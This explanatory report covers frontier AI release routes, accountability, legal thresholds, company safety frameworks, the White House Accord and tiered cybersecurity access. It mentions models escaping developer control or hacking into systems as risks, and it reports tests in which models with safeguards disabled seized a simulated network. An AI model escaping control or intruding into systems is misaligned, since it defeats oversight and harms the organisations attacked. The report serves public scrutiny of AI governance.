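# Safety standards for access to frontier AI models and their deployment, and how the public can hold developers to them

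## How frontier models reach users and what oversight means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike narrow systems that do one job, such as filtering spam. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides how to release it. American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

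A model that helps an engineer find a flaw in a company's software can also help an intruder find it. Developers therefore add safeguards: they filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, ban users, and train models to refuse certain requests. They have little settled practice to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk-management standards date from before frontier models and address narrow systems.

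A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the file on servers it controls and let people send requests, or it can publish the file. Most of what follows about control depends on that choice.

### The routes from developer to user

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one that anyone can download with its code and training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale. For frontier models, five routes matter in practice.

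The most familiar form of access is a chat product, a website or phone app where a person types a request and reads the answer. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and every request passes through them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor usage, limit the number of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, close accounts, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. Users can do only what the interface allows. Solaiman sees this restriction as a protection but also a drawback, because it limits what outside researchers can learn.

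An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A bank, for example, can use an API to build the model into its help desk. The developer still runs the model and has the same controls over it, but it deals with the bank and may know little about the bank's customers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, but the developer still holds the weights.

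In a restricted preview, the developer temporarily limits access to a hosted model to chosen customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic gave selected partners early access so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to the CBS News account in WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A preview lets the developer choose who uses the model, in addition to the usual controls over how they use it. This control is imperfect because, as Solaiman notes, a developer cannot fully see whether approved users are sharing passwords or screens.

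Company staff may use a model well before any customer sees it. During this internal deployment, the developer has full control of the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, described governance of this stage as apparently absent. A rule that takes effect only at public release would not cover it. Whether a rule on deployment does depends largely on how it defines "deploy". In most of the definitions the report examined, the term could cover more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use.

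The remaining route is to publish the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues call such a model "open-weight" rather than "open source" because developers usually withhold the training code and data. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine, retrain it and share it. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, speakers of minority languages can adapt the model to their needs, and researchers can study it without asking permission.

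Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, limit, repair or recall any copy. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere and remove its safety training. After reports that someone had used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes in breach of the licence, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concluded that legal protections give little practical security once the weights are released.

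Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed models that policymakers cannot ignore them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they trail by six months to a year. If that is right, limits on who may use a hosted model delay wider access to its capabilities by months, after which people may be able to download a comparable model.

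Control over a hosted model also depends on keeping its weights secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, though they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Weights have leaked, however. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened it to hosted use, though the company had planned to publish them later.

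Developers can also release a model through several of these routes in turn. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI instead published a version about 8% of that size. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners for study. OpenAI called this "staged release", which means releasing larger versions over time so that people can assess the effects of each before the next comes out.

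OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, although a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated groups could build their own such model. The absence of known misuse is therefore weak evidence that the release was safe. Releasing the model in stages allowed time to study it, but OpenAI could not take the full weights back once people had downloaded them.

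### Who wants access, and for what

Disputes over access to frontier models involve users, outside evaluators and governments. Louise Marie Hurel draws a similar division in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In it, the users most at issue are cybersecurity specialists, who want a model with strong hacking skills to find and fix holes in their own systems, but whose requests can look very much like an attacker's.

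Evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes one evaluator, METR, a nonprofit that gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before deployment. Such testing can require more access than a paying customer receives, such as a version of the model without its safeguards. Hurel finds no shared understanding of how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase.

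Governments have their own reasons to examine frontier models, chiefly protecting national security and enforcing their laws. The EU AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to request documents and evaluate models. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give agencies access for up to 30 days before release, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

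Policy should treat using a model and inspecting it as separate kinds of access. A government can consistently want fewer people to use a model and more people to inspect it, because a developer that turns away a user deprives that user of a tool, while one that turns away an evaluator or a regulator deprives everyone else of a check on what it says about its own product.

### Accountability, and three senses of "public"

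Commentators often use "transparency" and "accountability" as synonyms. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability more narrowly, which makes it possible to check whether it is present. He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

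Under Bovens's definition, an actor that explains itself only when it chooses to is not accountable, because it must have an obligation to do so, even an informal one. Publishing information to the general public is not enough either, since no particular body has to read it and respond. The actor must also face possible consequences, which can include bad publicity, calls for a resignation or a veto, as well as fines. Someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure.

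When a developer posts a safety report on its website, it provides information that can be used to hold it accountable. But it becomes accountable only once a body can question it and do something about a poor answer.

Bovens wrote about European public institutions, and his concept of accountability fits AI companies imperfectly. He treats accountability as retrospective, with actors answering for what they have already done, whereas much of the argument over frontier models is about giving permission in advance. Bovens would class most of that as "control", a wider category, though he adds that actors who expect hard questions adjust their conduct beforehand. Open-weight models also raise what he calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an outcome. One company trains the model, another retrains it and a third sells the product. Bengio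 and colleagues consider it unclear who should answer when a modified copy does harm.

"Public oversight" can mean that a public authority does the checking, that the law requires the checking, or that the public can see what the checkers found. Bovens (2006), in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, puts openness first, meaning that citizens should have access to the information, the debate and the verdict. Many proposals for AI promise "public" oversight without specifying which of the three they would deliver.

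The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a public authority within the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But developers take part under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed the office, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessment reports.

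Hatheway's argument that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight is too strong as a general rule. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet in the documents issued with their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several vulnerabilities. The same documents list none from CAISI.

### From company discretion to government intervention

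OpenAI alone set the release stages for GPT-2, picked the partners and decided what their findings meant. It recorded in August 2019 that Hugging Face, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had also chosen to hold back large models. Companies later made this discretion more regular by pledging, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frontier safety policies, also called safety frameworks. These policies work as if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has crossed a stated threshold of dangerous capability, the developer applies stated safeguards or withholds the model. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. However, the companies wrote the thresholds themselves, and Zhang describes the policies' real-world effectiveness as largely untested.

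Governments began to turn parts of this practice into law. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that the act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act also imposes documentation duties. The US federal government relied more on agreements and direct pressure. By May 2026, five large American developers were giving CAISI early access to their models. The June order kept government review voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that White House offices asked OpenAI later that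 month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration completed its framework for voluntary testing in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

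## What counts as a minimum safety standard

A safety standard specifies whom it covers, what they must achieve, what counts as proof, and what happens if they fail. It is a minimum standard if every covered developer must meet it and may exceed it. This definition is more useful for oversight than the broader one commentators often use, which includes all the rules for frontier AI that legislators, companies and the White House have published.

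Suppose a standard required any company that sells a hosted model with strong hacking skills to make the model refuse at least 99 of 100 harmful test requests. An outside laboratory would pick the requests and run the test, and a company that failed would have to withdraw the model until it passed. People could reasonably object to the number or the test, but an outsider could tell whether a company had complied, and a company that had not would face a penalty.

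A principle is much looser, because it only states a value. For example, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the accord as declaring every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that builds trust. Nobody could show that a developer had broken that principle. A pledge can be far more precise, but the company that made it can withdraw it, risking mainly its reputation. A best practice describes how well-run companies work, but a company that works differently breaks no rule unless someone has made the practice compulsory.

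Legislators can give a developer's pledge legal force, although the developer still chooses what to pledge. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes large developers liable to a penalty if they fail to follow their own frameworks.

Experience in other industries supports the four-part test, but only by analogy. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank RAND, compared seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a regime needs clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement, and that compliance is less consistent where any of these is weak. It also lists the need for a capable institution to run the regime. The regimes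 it compared protect sites and data from intruders and do not govern how a product behaves.

### Which developers and models the rules cover

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones must write a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act,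 uses the same two thresholds.

The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

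A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training starts whether the law will apply, but a model's abilities do not depend on compute alone. In distillation, for example, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities at much lower cost. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended text has no such clause. California's legislature acknowledged this limitation in SB 53's findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

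Both state laws also leave out companies that run other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a firm is not a frontier developer under the New York act if it only hosts or licenses another developer's model, or builds applications on it. Such a firm may still decide which safeguards apply to the model its customers use.

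A revenue test also misses laboratories with plenty of money but few sales. New York's original act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and spent $200 million on training frontier models, but sold little, would have counted as large under the original act but does not under the amended one. The argument for a revenue test is that writing and maintaining a framework costs money, and SB 53's findings mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Neither reason applies to a start-up that has billions of dollars and trains frontier models.

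The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill, would go further by counting a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A laboratory with less revenue would escape even the basic duties that California and New York impose on it.

A rule could instead cover any model with a specified dangerous ability, regardless of how much compute or money went into it. This would include a capable distilled model. But the developer would not learn that the rule applied until it had built the model and its tests had revealed the ability, which careless tests might never do. A rule based on estimated risk could also consider factors such as who uses the model and how good its safeguards are. But it would miss any danger that the estimate left out, and it would reward developers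 for optimistic assumptions.

These measures work best in combination. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whether a developer must assess its models depends on compute and revenue, and the precautions it takes then depend on the assessment. This order is sensible, but neither act requires anyone to assess a model below the compute threshold, however capable it is.

### From a limit on risk to a test of capability

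Suppose a regulator allows a developer no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected harm:

0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year

An accident that kills 1,000 people about once in 10,000 years causes an average of one death every ten years, though in almost every year nobody dies. A machine that kills one person every ten years has the same expected toll. Many people would judge the two risks differently, so a standard should state the severity and the probability as well as the expected toll.

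The standard also needs to specify what the limit applies to. If it applies to each developer, and ten developers each reach it, the expected toll is one death a year and the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 1,000. If it applies to each model, the total risk allowed grows with the number of models in use.

Other industries set limits like this. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between two such limits, safety regulators commonly require operators to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

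SB 53 sets the severity for such a limit but not the probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Each large developer defines its own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose such a risk.

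There is a good reason for the omission. To estimate the yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass killing, a developer would need to know how many people want to attempt one, how many would turn to the model, how much it would help them, and what else might stop them. There are few past cases on which to base these estimates. Researchers have started with cyberattacks, where data are better. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method, so far applied to nine kinds of attack, that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how each step would go without AI, and uses test scores to judge what AI changes. They regard the field as immature.

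Developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are based on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing rather than on how likely a disaster is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A company can test for that ability, at least roughly, without knowing how many such people exist.

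Capability tests don't measure how many people want to misuse an ability or how weak society's defences are, though both affect how dangerous the ability is. This swap also deprives the developer of its best argument for any particular safeguard. Without a quantified scenario, it cannot say whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is good enough or whether it needs to stop 99.9%. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability tests are poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, which model performance alone does not reveal.

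Capability thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin to account for such doubt, so that a developer acts before its tests show that a model has reached the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often lack this margin.

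### Absolute risk and added risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of harm. Added risk, which specialists call marginal risk, is how much a new model raises that chance above what it would be without the model. If existing tools give attackers a 1% chance a year of causing some disaster, and a new model raises it to 1.1%, the absolute risk is 1.1% a year and the added risk is 0.1 percentage points.

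Developers have a fair argument for using the second number. If anyone can get the same help from another source, withholding the model deprives the public of its benefits and protects nobody. But small increases add up. Ten successive models could each add 0.1 percentage points of risk, pass a test that allows that much, and together double the risk from 1% to 2%. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. They also found that companies measure from different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each company may measure against its rivals, the least careful company sets the baseline for all of them.

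European transport regulators apply a similar test, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. This test is less reassuring for AI because a new model tends to add to the number of capable models in circulation, whereas a new signalling system usually replaces the old one.

SB 53 partly keeps the baseline from rising with every model release. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse its model's answer by citing a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. The exemption covers only information, so it does not settle how to count a model that carries out an attack itself.

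### What company frameworks require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was once the best-known attempt by a company to bind itself to an absolute limit. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the safety and security measures needed at each to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it could not meet these requirements. Under the four-part test, the policy covered only one company, but it specified what would happen if that company failed to comply.

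Anthropic dropped that structure when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic declines to commit to following them alone. It explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

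The July 2026 version still contains a conditional promise to delay. The promise applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could, roughly speaking, replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it gives no protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but any company can do that.

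Critics disagree about how much was lost in the revision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he preferred that it abandon them openly rather than quietly break them later. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as a binding commitment on more than a dozen occasions. If outsiders relied on those assurances, the revision left them worse off. But the old commitment was always weaker than a standard, because Anthropic could rewrite it.

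Under the current policy, Anthropic's proof consists mainly of risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They cover its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. When an argument about added risk plays a major part in their decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. It must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Trust requests one, but a poor report has no automatic consequence.

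OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical", tied to general scenarios of harm. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". For some risks, the company calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Engineers in older industries also use safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases suit mature technologies better and cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of.

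These frameworks do fairly well at specifying what the developer must achieve, at least compared with a principle. They do badly on the rest of the test because each covers only one company, which judges its own evidence and can change the rules. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the frameworks mostly assess each danger separately and rarely explain how to add them up, so a model could stay just under every threshold and still pose an unacceptable total risk.

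State law only partly fills these gaps. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Anthropic also addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so it could breach its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

### The White House Accord

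Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page Accord of 29 September 2026, in which they agreed to put in place four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain unintended access to them. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and the fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement.

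Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign the Accord. Its signatories purport to speak for companies "training and deploying" frontier models. As Crowell & Moring point out, far more companies deploy such models than train them, and nothing obliges either group to join.

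The Accord is vaguer about what the signatories must achieve. The clause on hacking comes closest to requiring a result, since an outsider could in principle establish that a model had broken into a system. The rest mostly requires companies to have controls, without specifying how good they must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method for proving compliance. The board committee must see that the company fixes any problems, but nobody outside the company has a stated power to act if it does not. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

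According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and added dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

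The dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they do not make the Accord a safety standard, because a company could meet every deadline with weak controls and an auditor that checked only whether those controls were running. Much depends on the "minimum internal standards" due in January, and on whether the companies write them jointly or separately. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow the pace of AI development. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law "over time".

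### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

It is easy to confuse the decision about how much danger society should tolerate in return for a technology's benefits with the decision about whether a particular model stays within that limit. In the company frameworks, the developer makes both decisions.

Companies have some claim to set safety thresholds themselves. They know their models best and can tighten a threshold within days of discovering a new ability, while a legislature may need a year. Mitch and colleagues add that rules an industry helps to write tend to fit how companies operate, and companies may follow them more willingly. But a developer keeps the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high. Mitch and colleagues rate self-regulation low on both the security it achieves and the likelihood that companies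 comply. Anthropic argues in its own policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Specialists can turn such a figure into requirements that engineers can test, and they are better placed than politicians to notice when a test is poor. But frontier AI lacks the settled science that makes this work in aviation, and only a few well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous evaluations. Even if the science improves, an engineer who can show that a product will cause 0.1 expected deaths a year is not, for that reason, the right person to decide whether the product is worth it.

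Legislators can bind every developer, including those that would never sign a pledge, which addresses Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. Voters can also remove legislators from office. But legislators have so far avoided the central question of which capabilities bring a catastrophe too close. California and New York defined how severe a catastrophe must be and left that question to developers. Lawmakers also bargain, and New York's dropped distilled models and rewrote the definition of a large developer before the act took effect. Large companies may try to use the process against smaller ones. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies exploit safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

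The case for asking citizens directly what risk they would accept is that they would be the ones to die. Nobody asked them before exposing them to the risk, and a general election is a crude way to learn their views. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input on thresholds and for panels that bring different interests together, but find that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. Consulting the public would also be difficult because most people find it hard to compare a chance of 1 in 10,000 with one of 1 in a million, and a public panel could not see confidential test results.

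That last objection applies only to judging particular models. A panel does not need secret test results to consider what chance of 1,000 deaths would be tolerable in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software. It could recommend a figure, the legislature could debate and enact it, and an expert agency could judge whether each developer's evidence showed that its model met it. Until researchers can estimate such probabilities reliably, the agency would still have to use capability thresholds. But it could require developers to explain how each threshold relates to the figure, which neither the state laws nor the Accord now requires.

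## Who may use a frontier model

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can offer tiered access instead of selling the model to everyone or withholding it. Under tiered access, different users get different capabilities according to who they are and what they need. This works only for hosted models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI used it for cybersecurity in 2026.

Anthropic first limited access to its unreleased model Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) brought together eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to look for flaws in their own software with the model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15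 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

On 6 October Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to cover its Mythos models. Security professionals apply to join the program, and Glasswing members are moving into its top tier. OpenAI now runs its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, under the name Daybreak.

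### What each tier includes

Members of the public get a developer's ordinary product with its full safeguards. Anthropic's is Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, but its safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the first Fable model passed some high-risk requests to an older model, and that Anthropic expected to divert some legitimate security work too. OpenAI likewise applies standard safeguards to anyone it has not approved. Ordinary users of either company's models can still check code for flaws and fix them.

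Approved users meet fewer refusals. The two companies divide them as follows.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Confirming reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Individuals, organisations and governments |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attack tests, controlled research into new flaws | Businesses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Much the same work as Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations |
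| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

OpenAI's safeguards also vary by model. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone below Red. Even Red users need separate approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber. Some safeguards remain at every level. Anthropic forbids all its members to use the models for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, and a cybersecurity approval does not relax its safeguards on biology.

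### From application to withdrawal

Applicants must first prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to have a physical government photo ID and a phone that can take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and should apply from an account on their own email domain. OpenAI accepts individuals only if they are at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device that prevents someone from getting in with a stolen password alone. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check also includes a government ID.

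An applicant's purpose is harder to establish than its identity. Both companies ask applicants to describe their security work, and Anthropic also asks Red Team Access applicants for evidence it can check elsewhere. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

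OpenAI publishes less about how it decides. It considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has been delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews every such application in depth with the US government. A firm that qualifies only for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits.

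Both companies continue to supervise people after approving them. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, and staff review cases that its automated systems flag. Members may not use their access to serve customers unless Anthropic separately approves that service. In a managed service, for example, the security firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished work. OpenAI bans resale and does not reduce safeguards until an administrator turns on that option for chosen users or projects.

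Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can remove an individual whose account no longer meets its security requirements. If someone fails its identity check and remains ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI once found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised, but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of regaining access.

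### How much harm the capability could do

The argument for this vetting depends on four claims: some people would use the capability to do serious harm, defenders benefit from having it first, screening can tell defenders from attackers, and attackers have no good substitute. If any of these claims is false, the restrictions burden honest users and protect few people.

The best recent evidence on harm comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research systems, but not how to do it. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12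 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed on the range. Skilled attackers could already break into networks, but at that price much less skilled attackers could afford to try breaking into many.

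The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended, though it gave them no login credentials. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

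Disabling the safeguards makes the test more relevant to tiered access, because it shows roughly what a malicious user might do if both the screening and the remaining safeguards failed. The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation, because a model that needs 15 hours may give an alert security team time to remove it, and AISI did not test that.

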